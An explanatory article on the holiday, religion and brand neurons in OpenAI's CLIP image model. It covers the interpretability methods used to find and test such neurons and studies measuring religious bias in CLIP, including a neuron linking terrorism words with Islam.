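# Holiday, religion and brand neurons in CLIP

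## What is a multimodal neuron in CLIP, and how is one studied?

A multimodal neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to the same theme in photographs, drawings and pictures of written words. The best-known examples come from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI introduced in January 2021. Two months later, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described many of these units in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* and sorted them by hand into families. Some respond to regions of the world, some to famous people, some to emotions or colours, and three of the families concern holidays, religions and brands. The paper examines the people, emotion and region families at length but gives the holiday, religion and brand families one sentence each. Most of the evidence for those three therefore comes from the study's general methods.

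### How CLIP learns

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both from scratch on 400 million image-caption pairs from public sources on the internet. To cover a broad range of subjects, they searched for captions that contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and the titles of its more searched articles, so they probably included the major holidays, religions and brands.

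In their first attempt, the network had to predict the exact words of each caption. Training was slow, since so many different wordings can go with the same picture. They switched to an easier task: given N images and their N captions, shuffled together, work out which belongs to which. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1. The score for pairing them is

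$$s_{ij} = e^{t}\,(u_i \cdot v_j)$$

where the dot product measures how closely the two embeddings point the same way, and $t$ is a learned number that controls how sharply the scores differ. Of the $N^2$ possible pairings, N are real and $N^2 - N$ are false. Training minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

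The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the right image for caption $i$. The batch size N was 32,768, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. After training, the same scores can be used for zero-shot classification. A user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the description that scores highest against the image.

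CLIP's loss falls when it uses anything in a picture that helps identify the caption, and written words are very useful for this. The caption to a photograph of a shop front, for example, is quite likely to repeat the name over the door. Radford and colleagues noticed early in development that CLIP had learned to recognize text in images. To test this ability, they rendered sentences from SST-2, a sentiment dataset, as images and fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's representation of them. The classifier reached 80.5% accuracy, on par with a basic method that works on the text itself. CLIP did much worse on handwritten digits and on photographs of house numbers. It recognizes clean, digitally drawn words best, and researchers later used this kind of text to study its neurons.

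Cultural themes help for a similar reason. Goh and colleagues point out that captioning a picture from the internet takes more than naming the objects in it. Captioning a photograph from a stadium, for example, requires knowing the sport and perhaps the players. The researchers expect any text encoder to form features for topics, and the image encoder needs visual counterparts of those features if the two embeddings are to match. The contrastive loss may not be essential, since the features of an earlier version of the model, trained to predict the caption text, seemed to them much the same.

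### What counts as a neuron

OpenAI trained CLIP in several sizes. Goh and colleagues studied neurons from four models and concentrated on RN50x4, a mid-sized one whose image encoder is a ResNet, a standard type of convolutional network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map with high values wherever its pattern occurs. Feucht and Bau (2024) note in *Neuron Interpretation* that some researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" only for a single position within it. In their 2021 study, Goh and colleagues call the whole channel a neuron. The neurons they discuss are in the last convolutional layer of the image encoder, which has 2,560 of them in RN50x4. A pooling layer then weights the positions in each map and combines the maps into the single embedding that CLIP compares with captions.

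The channel may not be the best unit to study. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, split each neuron's effect on the embedding into separate paths through the pooling layer's parallel "attention heads". In RN50x16, a larger relative of RN50x4, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, stayed at 70.7% when they limited each path to a single direction in the embedding space, but fell to 66.9% when they limited each whole neuron to one direction. So a neuron can push the output in more than one direction at once. One neuron that fired for butterflies had a path that was most active for butterflies on clothing. A one-word label may therefore cover several things that the network later separates, though even the separate paths sometimes mixed unrelated subjects.

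### From the Spider-Man neuron to a set of tools

Unit 244 of RN50x4 is the standard example. It fires for photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, for comic-book drawings and spider icons, and for an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare it with a unit from InceptionV1, an older image classifier, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawn faces or text.

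Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh, two of the paper's authors, found unit 244 by looking at dataset examples. To do this, a researcher runs a large collection of images through the encoder, records how strongly the neuron fires for each, and looks at the images with the strongest responses. These are real pictures, so the neuron certainly responds to them, but it is less clear what in them it responds to. A photograph of Spider-Man, for example, contains a costume, a web pattern, a lot of red and often some lettering.

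Feature visualization gets around this by building an image from random pixels. It calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Shapes emerge because they raise the neuron's activation. The technique can also show whether a neuron is polysemantic, or responds to several unrelated things. For example, a unit in InceptionV1 fires for cars and for cats' heads. Its visualization contains an entire cat's head, whiskers included, alongside the chrome and corners of a car. Goh and colleagues concluded that the unit responds to both, not just to a resemblance between headlights and eyes.

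For text, the researchers drew single English words as images, fed them to the image encoder and ranked the words by how strongly each neuron fired. The text encoder isn't used, so the network has to read the words from the pixels. The ranking is a quick way to sort thousands of neurons. In RN50x4, the top five words were all place words for 64 neurons (2.5%), and with a somewhat looser standard the researchers put the share of region neurons at about 4%. The weakness of the ranking is that every neuron has a top five, including neurons that barely respond to text. It is also of little use for studying other languages. The researchers did find neurons that respond to French, German or Spanish words, but they found no case in which a word in a non-Latin script activated neurons for its meaning.

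A neuron like unit 244 causes trouble for ordinary feature visualization, because it has several facets: distinct kinds of image that all make it fire. The optimization tends either to blend them into nonsense or to settle on one and miss the rest. Goh and colleagues therefore devised faceted feature visualization, which steers the picture towards a chosen theme. They collect images of the theme, say text, and train a linear probe (a simple classifier that adds up weighted activations) on a lower layer of the network to tell those images from ordinary photographs. Then they look for the image $x$ that maximises

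$$f(g(x)) + w \cdot \big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g$ is the lower part of the network, which turns the image into intermediate activations, and $f$ is the rest, which turns those into the neuron's activation. The term $f(g(x))$ alone is ordinary feature visualization. The gradient $\nabla f(g(x))$ gives how much the neuron's firing would rise if each intermediate activation rose slightly. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so $g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))$ roughly lists how much each intermediate feature contributes to the firing. The probe weights $w$ are high for features typical of the theme, so the added term is large when the neuron fires because of those features.

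With a text probe, the optimization favours images in which letter shapes drive the neuron, so the images for unit 244 should show something like the letters of "spider". With a logo probe, it favours emblem-like shapes. A simpler formula, $f(g(x)) + w \cdot g(x)$, would reward letter shapes whether or not they matter to the neuron, and it produced far worse pictures in practice.

A text probe rewards lettering, so it should produce some for a great many neurons. The evidence is therefore in what the letters spell, which can be quite specific. An early visualization of a neuron for southern Africa contained the word "Imbewu", which the researchers did not recognize until they learned it was the title of a South African television drama.

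Goh and colleagues also went from neurons to captions. They approximated CLIP's final score with a formula linear in the image neurons and, for a given neuron, searched for the text that raised the score most. For a happiness neuron, the search produced strings about smiles, though they cherry-picked the ones they printed. For emotion words, they also fed in a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the neuron that their formula linked most strongly to a word, and confirmed that the score for that word went up. This intervention is better evidence than any picture that the network uses a neuron in the way its label suggests, but they report it only for emotions.

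### Looking below the top of the range

All the methods that start from a neuron's strongest responses miss most of its activity, which is weaker. Conditional probability plots are meant to cover the weaker activity too. The researchers divided the range of a neuron's activation, from strongest inhibition to strongest firing, into equal steps. For each step, they drew a fixed number of images from a validation set that resembled the training data, and they had to check millions of images to fill the extreme steps. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The plot shows the share of images in each category at each activation level.

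The team labelled about 650 images for a Donald Trump neuron, and more than 90% of those that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Values that high do occur because activations have much thicker tails than a bell curve. For an East Africa neuron, the strongest activations were mostly for flags and country names, but the medium ones, which are far more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity, a pattern the top dataset examples would not have revealed.

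Hiding the activations keeps the labeller from adjusting labels to match them, but the categories in the plots still came from the researchers' hypothesis about the neuron. The plots also measure only precision. The Trump neuron's plot, for example, shows how likely a strongly activating image is to be of Trump, but doesn't show recall, which is how likely an image of Trump is to activate the neuron strongly. The researchers made these plots for three neurons (Trump, East Africa and mental illness), none of which belongs to the holiday, religion or brand families.

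### How many neurons make sense

To estimate how common interpretable neurons are, Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 from the last convolutional layer. They judged 38 of them interpretable (76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64 to 88%). Another nine (18%) were polysemantic, but with facets that made sense separately, and three (6%) they could not interpret. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the chance that other people would have judged the same images differently. It is easy to see a theme in a set of images once someone has suggested one. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) used a numerical selectivity index instead, and found neurons that responded to both a colour and its written name, including in shallower layers.

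CLIP can recognise a concept even if researchers have found no neuron for it. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, CLIP can often identify that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspect that the information is spread over many neurons.

The authors referred readers who wanted to examine the other families to Microscope, an online catalogue that OpenAI built so that researchers could link to individual neurons and check claims about them. It held visualizations and dataset examples for every neuron in RN50x4. OpenAI's announcement of Microscope was still online in August 2026, but the catalogue itself may no longer work. OpenAI also released the weights of RN50x4, so anyone willing to do the work can produce the visualizations again.

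### Halle Berry and the grandmother neuron

The study takes its framing from neuroscience. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues, recording from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients, reported a neuron that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Unit 244 clearly resembles that neuron. Goh and colleagues resist reading their units as "grandmother neurons", hypothetical cells that respond only to one's grandmother, because the units also fire, more weakly, for things associated with their main theme. A Barack Obama neuron also fires for Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron for breakfast. They prefer to think of each neuron as a visual version of the topic features found in models of word meaning. They are wary even of the term "concept neuron", which they think invites people to read too much into these units.

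Human neurons can also respond to more than one person. The "Jennifer Aniston" neuron responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow as well, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. No experiment can establish that a neuron fires for only one person, because nobody can test every concept, as Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* explains. Only some of these neurons respond to both pictures and written names. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 86 of 314 selective units did.

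Neuroscientists also disagree about what the human cells encode. *A human single-neuron dataset for face perception* argues that neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to faces that look alike, which might explain how responses to particular people arise. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, reject a study along these lines. They object that it showed each picture only once and set a weak threshold for what counted as a response, and that the neurons fired 438 milliseconds after the picture, too late for visual perception. Quian Quiroga is defending his own discovery, but the objections are specific. Visual similarity would also have trouble explaining a response to a written name.

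CLIP's training gives a stronger reason to doubt the analogy. In her notes with Bau, Feucht calls the analogy a little odd, because CLIP's whole task is to match images with text and it could hardly succeed without high-level themes. She was surprised, though, that some themes end up in a single neuron. According to the notes, Gabriel Kreiman, a co-author of the 2005 paper, has since come to doubt that line of work.

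Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence on the other side in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*. They compared various networks with brain scans and found that multimodality was a key factor in how well a network accounted for hippocampal activity. But these scans pool the activity of many cells, and Arruda and Quian Quiroga note that neighbouring cells in this part of the brain usually respond to unrelated things. The result therefore supports a resemblance between whole systems, but doesn't show whether unit 244 works like the Halle Berry neuron.

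## What do the holiday, religion and brand neurons respond to, and how strong is the evidence?

According to Goh and colleagues, holiday neurons respond to a holiday's name, decorations and traditional trappings. Religion neurons respond to features of a particular religion, such as symbols, iconography, buildings and texts. Brand neurons respond to brand identities, much as person neurons respond to people.

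The families appear in a diagram near the start of the paper, where each neuron has a feature visualization and a short label. The diagram mixes neurons selected from four CLIP models, so it doesn't show how many neurons of each kind any one model has. The text names hardly any of them. Two later summaries of the paper list some of the labels. One gives Halloween, birthday and Hanukkah as holiday neurons, and Nike, NASA, Spotify and "big tech" as brand neurons. The other mentions Catholicism, birthdays and Nike. Only birthdays and Nike appear in both, and the first summary changes some of the paper's other examples, so the remaining names are probably right but less certain.

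If the lists are right, the families are quite loosely defined. Catholicism is a branch of a religion, NASA is a government agency and "big tech" is presumably a group of companies. A separate family of time neurons responds to signs of a season, day, month or era. Pumpkins and fallen leaves would fit either a Halloween neuron or an autumn neuron, and the researchers had to decide by hand where such a neuron belonged.

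### The Jesus Christ neuron

The paper's fullest description of a neuron with a religious theme is of the Jesus Christ neuron, in the section on people. This neuron responds to Christian symbols such as crosses and crowns of thorns, to paintings of Jesus and to his written name. Its feature visualization shows him as a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary.

The Jesus neuron could just as well belong to the religion family. No photographs of Jesus exist, so CLIP could only learn to recognise him from art, actors, symbols and words, and a cross represents Christianity more than it depicts Jesus. The visualization is good evidence that the neuron responds to iconography, since the optimization started from random pixels and produced a standard subject of Christian painting. But the researchers don't report how strongly the neuron fires for an empty church, for Mary alone or for an ordinary mother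 and baby, so it is hard to tell whether it responds to Jesus specifically or to Christianity in general.

There is a little independent evidence of features that respond to religious themes. Hough, Liu and Ryan (2021), in *CLIP enrichment circuits*, mention a "Buddha" feature in the final layer of RN50, a smaller model than RN50x4, but don't describe it further. One of their methods was to show the network an image of a word and look for the channels that responded most. At first this found only channels that respond to any text, but subtracting the response to the nonsense string "eeeeee" gave more meaningful results.

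### Religious texts in other scripts

The definition of religion neurons includes texts, so it matters what CLIP can read. CLIP recognises many non-Latin scripts, including Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, and each activates the neurons for the matching region of the world. However, Goh and colleagues found no sign that CLIP understands words written in non-Latin scripts.

A religion neuron could therefore respond to a page of an English Bible because of words such as "Lord" and "Gospel". For a Torah scroll or a page of the Quran, its response probably depends on the look of the script, the ornament, the layout or the scroll itself. If so, a secular poem in fine Arabic calligraphy might activate it just as strongly as a verse of scripture. The paper does not compare sacred and secular pages in the same script and style, which would settle this. The same limit should apply to holidays. A Hanukkah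 neuron may respond to the name in Latin letters but not in Hebrew, unless it has learned the Hebrew word as a shape.

The evidence is better for words in Latin letters, though it concerns the whole layer rather than single neurons. The researchers drew words as images, recorded the whole layer's activations and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. They then looked for the words with the most similar activations. The closest words to "Jesus" were Christ, God, Bible, Gods, Praise, Christians, Lord, Christian, Gospel and Baptist. An older set of word embeddings, learned from text alone, put Satan, Indra, Vishnu and Parvati among the closest words to "Jesus". In this example, CLIP's layer separates Christianity from Hinduism better than the older embeddings do.

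The neighbours of the brand name "xbox" included Gaming, Nintendo, Playstation, Sony and Microsoft, but also Box and Lightbox, which are unrelated to games consoles. So the layer groups written words mostly by meaning and partly by spelling.

### Brands compared with people

The Donald Trump neuron fires most strongly for Trump and more weakly for people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. If brand neurons work the same way, a Nike neuron would fire most strongly for the logo and the name, and more weakly for running shoes or athletes the company sponsors. The paper has no measurements that would confirm this.

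The comparison also suggests that most brands have no neuron of their own, because CLIP represents the vast majority of the people it recognises through combinations of neurons instead. Which people get their own neuron varies from model to model, though it seems to depend partly on how common they are in the training data and how strongly the public reacts to them. If brands follow the same pattern, a brand neuron in one CLIP model may be missing from another.

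Brands also affect neurons outside the brand family. The word "volkswagen" strongly activates a neuron for Germany, and the Tesla logo, like the British flag, inhibits the East Africa neuron. So a neuron that responds strongly to a brand name counts as a brand neuron only if it responds more strongly to the brand than to the brand's country, products and competitors.

### The Christmas/"Ass" neuron

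Goh and colleagues name one holiday neuron that responds to both Christmas and "ass". They list it with a neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another for actors and velociraptors. All three are polysemantic, but the unrelated things each responds to seem to be linked by spelling. "Philadelphia" and "Philip" begin with the same letters, and "actor" looks a bit like the end of "velociraptor". The link between "Christmas" and "ass" is presumably the letters they share.

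The researchers call such neurons "conjoined". The idea is that two concepts overlap superficially in one facet, such as spelling, and the neuron then comes to respond to other facets of each. A neuron that first responded to similar strings of letters could end up responding both to Santa Claus and to something unrelated to Christmas.

The paper offers three possible reasons for the overlap. It may be left over from early in training, when the network couldn't yet distinguish the two words. The words may still be hard to distinguish in some conditions, such as very large type. Or sharing a neuron may let the network represent more concepts than it has neurons, which is called the superposition hypothesis. The paper also notes that the links may be coincidences, since each concept has so many facets that some are bound to overlap.

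In the last block of RN50, unit 11 fires most strongly for babies but also for American football. Hough and colleagues traced this mixture to the two values that each channel in the block adds together, one newly computed and one carried over from the previous block. For unit 11, the new value responds to babies and the carried-over value responds to football. When they ran the network on the unit's own feature visualization, about 85% of the unit's input came from the new value and 15% from the carried-over value.

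But that can't be the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. In around 86% of the channels, more than 90% of the input was carried over from the previous block, so the last block added very little. The study didn't trace a Christmas neuron.

### How good the labels are

The researchers chose each label after looking at hundreds of images that activated the neuron, as well as its feature visualizations, so the labels are unlikely to be badly wrong. For example, a neuron labeled "Halloween" very probably responds to Halloween pictures.

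However, looking only at images that activate a supposed Halloween neuron leaves out the pictures of Halloween that don't. It also makes it easy to choose a label that is too narrow. If the strongest examples all show Halloween, the neuron may respond to Halloween, to costumes, or to orange and black. The images that activate a neuron most strongly may also differ from those that usually activate it, as with the East Africa neuron. A religion neuron could likewise respond most strongly to crosses or domes, and moderately to something quite different.

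Conditional probability plots would help, but the three in the paper are for neurons in other families. Nick Cammarata made them by labelling more than 1,500 images, or about 500 per neuron. For the Trump neuron, the team also searched Google Images for various public figures giving a speech at a microphone, removed the unclear pictures and measured how strongly each person activated the neuron. This method can help reveal cases the neuron misses, because the images are chosen by subject and not by activation. The researchers could have done the same with pictures of ten different holidays, but they report no such test for any of the three families.

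### A test against sibling concepts

Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, devised a stricter test of a neuron's label. They compare images of the concept with images of its siblings, meaning other things of the same kind. For Easter, the siblings would be other holidays. The score is the share of pairs in which the image of the concept activates the neuron more strongly than the image of a sibling:

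$$s(c) = \frac{1}{|E_c|\,|E_{\bar{c}}|}\sum_{x \in E_c}\;\sum_{y \in E_{\bar{c}}} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x) > f(y)\right]$$

Here $E_c$ is the set of images of the concept, $E_{\bar{c}}$ is the set of images of its siblings, and $f$ is the neuron's activation. The bracketed term is 1 if the concept image activates the neuron more than the sibling image does, and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, three Easter images activate a neuron at 5, 4 and 2, and three images of other holidays activate it at 3, 1 and 0. If each Easter image is paired with each of the others, the Easter image has the higher activation in 8 of the 9 pairs (all but 2 against 3), for a score of 0.89. A neuron that responded equally to all celebrations would score about 0.5. If the Easter images were compared with random photographs of trucks and trees instead, the same neuron would score close to 1, and the label "Easter"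 would seem much more accurate than it is.

Hoang and colleagues automated the whole process. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most, out of a million from the internet, and kept the 36 that were most alike. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, proposed a label. A language model then named five sibling concepts and wrote captions. From the captions, an image generator made 50 pictures of the labeled concept and 50 of its siblings, which gives 2,500 pairs.

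They applied the new method to the first 512 of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer of CLIP's ResNet-50. MILAN, an earlier labelling tool, had labelled 168 of those neurons simply "text". The new method often found the particular word or subject that the neuron responded to, such as video games. But none of the neurons they discuss is for a holiday or a religion. The closest to a brand is neuron 11, labelled "nfl team merchandise". It scored 0.984, which means that pictures of NFL merchandise activated it more strongly than pictures of things like tennis merchandise in 2,460 of 2,500 pairs.

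This is very probably the same unit 11 that Hough and colleagues found to fire most strongly for babies. Both teams studied the final layer of the same model, and both found football. The two results don't contradict each other, since tennis outfits are siblings of NFL merchandise and babies are not. The test never showed the neuron a set of babies, and keeping only the most similar images would tend to remove them before the labelling began. (The two teams also used different image collections, which may affect which theme came out on top.)

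For the same reason, the Christmas/"Ass" neuron might score very well as a Christmas neuron. The test is good at detecting a label that is too narrow, such as "Easter" for a neuron that responds to every holiday, but it can miss a second, unrelated meaning.

The result also depends on the choice of siblings. Hanukkah could be compared with other Jewish holidays or with other winter holidays, and a neuron might pass one test and fail the other. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model sometimes chooses a parent category that is too broad, which makes the test easier.

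### Neurons in transformer versions of CLIP

OpenAI also trained versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and processes them together. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied neurons in one such version, ViT-B/32. Removing a single neuron there does little, because many others encode the same concept and make up for it. They instead calculated how each neuron affects the output through later attention layers. This effect was significant for less than 2% of images, and they could approximate it well by a single direction in the space that images and captions share. They described each direction as a weighted sum of texts.

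The descriptions were often mixed. Neuron 4 matched falling snowflakes, people in extreme weather and a photograph "taken during a holiday service". Its top single words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". It looks like a winter neuron that also responds to some Christmas content. Neuron 2914 matched stretch limousines, pinstriped suits, the neck folds of a bullmastiff and a caricature of a celebrity endorsing a brand. Neither neuron would be a good candidate for the holiday or brand family.

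The mixtures can make CLIP misclassify pictures. Gandelsman and colleagues generated pictures that combined an object from one class with unrelated things that shared neurons with another class. In the task with dogs and deer, an average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures fooled the model, compared with 0.3 when they chose the neurons at random. For most pairs, the average was between 5 and 8.

This means a Halloween or Nike neuron may not exist in every CLIP model, but it doesn't refute the 2021 labels. The transformer's neurons are in its middle and later layers and have a different role from those in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet. The texts also came from lists of common words and descriptions of ImageNet classes, which may not suit holidays and religions well.

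Automatic descriptions can also suggest a brand where there is none. When Bu and Gandelsman matched parts of a ResNet CLIP model to words, "cnn" was the top word for one path through a neuron whose most strongly activating images showed people.

### Searching with sparse autoencoders

If single neurons mix several concepts, researchers can look for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that they train on the activations of a model they want to understand. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from just a few of them:

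$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i} a_i \mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activations for one image, the $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the directions in the dictionary, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and most of the $a_i$ are zero. A picture of a Christmas shop window might then be described by one direction for Christmas, one for glass and one for a brand, even if no single neuron represents any of them. In the examples in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), the original features were polysemantic, while those from the autoencoder picked out blond hair, land or water backgrounds, and images with writing on them.

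In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 30,000 components on several transformer versions of CLIP, with at most 64 components active for any image. They found hundreds of surprising components, linked to words with several meanings, compound nouns, writing in images and quirks of the dataset. These categories are sources of confusion rather than themes, so they don't show whether CLIP has components for holidays, religions or brands.

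*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) validated more than 120 named concepts. The examples it discusses include smiles, groups of three, Ireland and Germany, but no holiday, religion or brand. It also showed that adjusting a component can change what the model retrieves. Turning up the "germany" component for a picture of an Irish police car made a German police car the second-closest match. Nobody seems to have tried this with a component for Christmas or Islam. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) sorts CLIP's features by what it calls information scope, not by theme, so it doesn't help here.

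The lack of holidays, religions and brands may come from the methods rather than from CLIP. Dreyer and colleagues trained their dictionaries on ImageNet, which consists largely of animals and everyday objects, and a dictionary is unlikely to have a separate entry for something rare in its training images. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained on more varied pictures from the web, but they named components by matching them to a fixed vocabulary and could name only about 140 of the thousands in one dictionary. A component for Hanukkah could be among the unnamed ones.

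## Do these neurons show that CLIP is biased about religions and brands?

The strongest evidence of religious bias in CLIP's neurons is a neuron outside the religion family. Goh and colleagues found that it responds to images of the words "Terrorism", "Attack", "Horror" and "Afraid", and also to images of "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". They discuss it with the region neurons, where they mention a terrorism neuron that responds to the Middle East, and again in a short passage on bias.

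OpenAI's announcement of the research describes a "Middle East" neuron, unit 1895, that is associated with terrorism. This could be the same neuron that fires for both "Terrorism" and "Allah", but the two texts don't establish that. The difference matters a little. A Middle East neuron might fire for terrorism because so many news pictures from the region are about war, whereas a neuron that fires for both words links violence to the religion itself.

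A single neuron is weak evidence of bias because many of CLIP's neurons are polysemantic. The Christmas/"Ass" neuron, for example, doesn't show that CLIP is biased about Christmas. So the researchers checked whether the association also appears across the whole layer.

### Comparing words across the whole layer

For this check they used the same comparison of drawn words that sensibly placed "Jesus" near "Christ" and "xbox" near "Nintendo". It relies on what they call image-based word embeddings. If $a(w)$ is the layer's list of activations for a picture of the word $w$, and the sum covers 10,000 English words, the embedding is

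$$v(w) = a(w) - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{w'} a(w')$$

They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The subtraction matters because all the pictures show black letters on a white background. In a layer of three neurons, for example, the first might respond to black text on white and the other two to separate themes. If one word gives the activations (10, 1, 0) and another gives (10, 0, 1), their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, although the words have no theme in common. Subtracting the shared part, (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a similarity of 0.

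With the average removed, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" had a similarity of 0.52, the highest the researchers saw for any word that doesn't contain "terror". Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a similarity of about 0.98, but most of that comes from the shared background.

The ranking is more informative than the number 0.52. If the names of other religions were among the words compared, they all scored lower. But the researchers don't give those scores, so the gap could be large or small.

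The measure also can't distinguish a hostile association from a shared topic. Captions in which Muslims condemn a terrorist attack would pair the two words just as captions that blame Muslims would. The test used only printed words, so it doesn't show how the layer responds to a photograph of a mosque or a woman in a headscarf.

### A warning sign or a prejudice?

Goh and colleagues found neurons that represent, or relate closely to, many characteristics that discrimination law protects, including age, gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability. They think such a neuron could do harm if the other things it responds to reflect a prejudice, or if later stages of a system use it to treat people unfairly.

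But in their view, a neuron for a sensitive topic doesn't by itself make a network prejudiced, and might even help. For example, a "toxic" neuron that responds to hate speech and sexual content could help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. They call such neurons a warning sign, and think studying them could reveal biases that people rarely look for, such as a model treating parents differently because a child's drawing is visible in the background.

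This is a good defence of an ordinary religion neuron, because CLIP can hardly caption a picture of a mosque without recognising one. It is a weaker defence of the terrorism/Islam neuron, because you can't tell from that neuron's activation alone whether the picture concerns a religion or an attack. CLIP could still separate the two with other neurons, so the effect on its output is still unknown.

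OpenAI's announcement is more pessimistic and predicts that these associations will probably remain whether people fine-tune CLIP or use it without further training. The study itself measured associations inside the model, not unfair treatment of religious groups. Its analysis of emotion words comes closest to examining output. The researchers followed the connections from sentences such as "I feel pressured" back to the image neurons and found that a neuron for Asian culture contributes to "pressured" and an LGBT neuron to "accepted". They report no such analysis for sentences about religion.

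Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) found the same gap with another method in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*. They started from random noise and adjusted the image until CLIP matched it closely with a chosen text. For "A successful student in university", a second CLIP model classified 98% of the resulting images as men. But they warn that such biases need not appear when people use CLIP for tasks other than generating images.

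### How CLIP scores pictures of religions

The most direct test of CLIP's output on religion comes from *Multi-Modal Bias* (2023). Janghorbani and de Melo collected pictures of Islam, Christianity, Judaism, Buddhism and Hinduism from Flickr. For each religion, they retrieved the 1,000 most relevant pictures for a set of 10 to 12 keywords, had people remove the unsuitable ones and kept 250 of the rest at random. They then used OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a transformer version of CLIP, to match the pictures with 60 positive and 60 negative words.

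Of the 15 words that matched Islam best, 11 were negative, including "impoverished", "terrorist" and "extremist". For Judaism, 12 were negative, including "extremist" and "murderer". For each of the other three religions, at least 12 of the 15 were positive. The result for Judaism shows how much a search through neurons can miss, since Goh and colleagues mention no similar association for Jews.

To put a number on the difference, Janghorbani and de Melo first gave each picture $w$ a score:

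$$\varphi(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

If $A$ is the set of negative words and $B$ the set of positive ones, a higher score means that the picture lies closer to the negative words. They then compared two groups of pictures, $X$ and $Y$:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x \in X}\varphi(x) - \operatorname*{mean}_{y \in Y}\varphi(y)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\varphi(w)}$$

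| Group X | Group Y | d |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | Christian | 1.72 |
| Jewish | Christian | 1.69 |
| Muslim | Hindu | 1.65 |
| Muslim | Buddhist | 1.62 |
| Jewish | Buddhist | 1.61 |
| Muslim | Jewish | 0.47 |
| Christian | Buddhist | −0.75 |

These differences are very large. The standard deviation in the formula covers both groups together, so $d$ can't exceed 2 when the groups are equal in size. A value of 1.72 means the two averages are about 3.4 within-group standard deviations apart, so nearly every Muslim picture must have scored as more negative than nearly every Christian one.

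Part of the gap in this comparison may just be correct recognition, because the positive words included "saint", "angel" and "blessing", which accurately describe many Christian pictures. The pictures may also differ in ways that have little to do with religion. If more of the Muslim pictures happened to show poor streets, "impoverished" would match the streets rather than the religion.

Janghorbani and de Melo avoided the first problem in a second test, which replaced the words with pleasant pictures, such as babies and butterflies, and unpleasant ones, such as prisons and injuries. This test uses only the image encoder, the half of CLIP that contains the neurons. The difference between Muslim and Christian pictures was still 1.61. With text alone it was 1.48, so both halves of CLIP contribute.

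The researchers also reduced the bias by removing 54 dimensions of the embedding, about a tenth of the total. This cut the Muslim–Christian difference from 1.72 to 0.57, while accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled pictures, fell only from 80.1% to 78.8%. They chose the dimensions by how much removing each one lowered the same bias score, so the improvement might be smaller on a different test. But the number of dimensions suggests that the bias doesn't come from a single unit, and that switching off one terrorism/Islam neuron would probably leave much of it in place.

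### Faces and training captions

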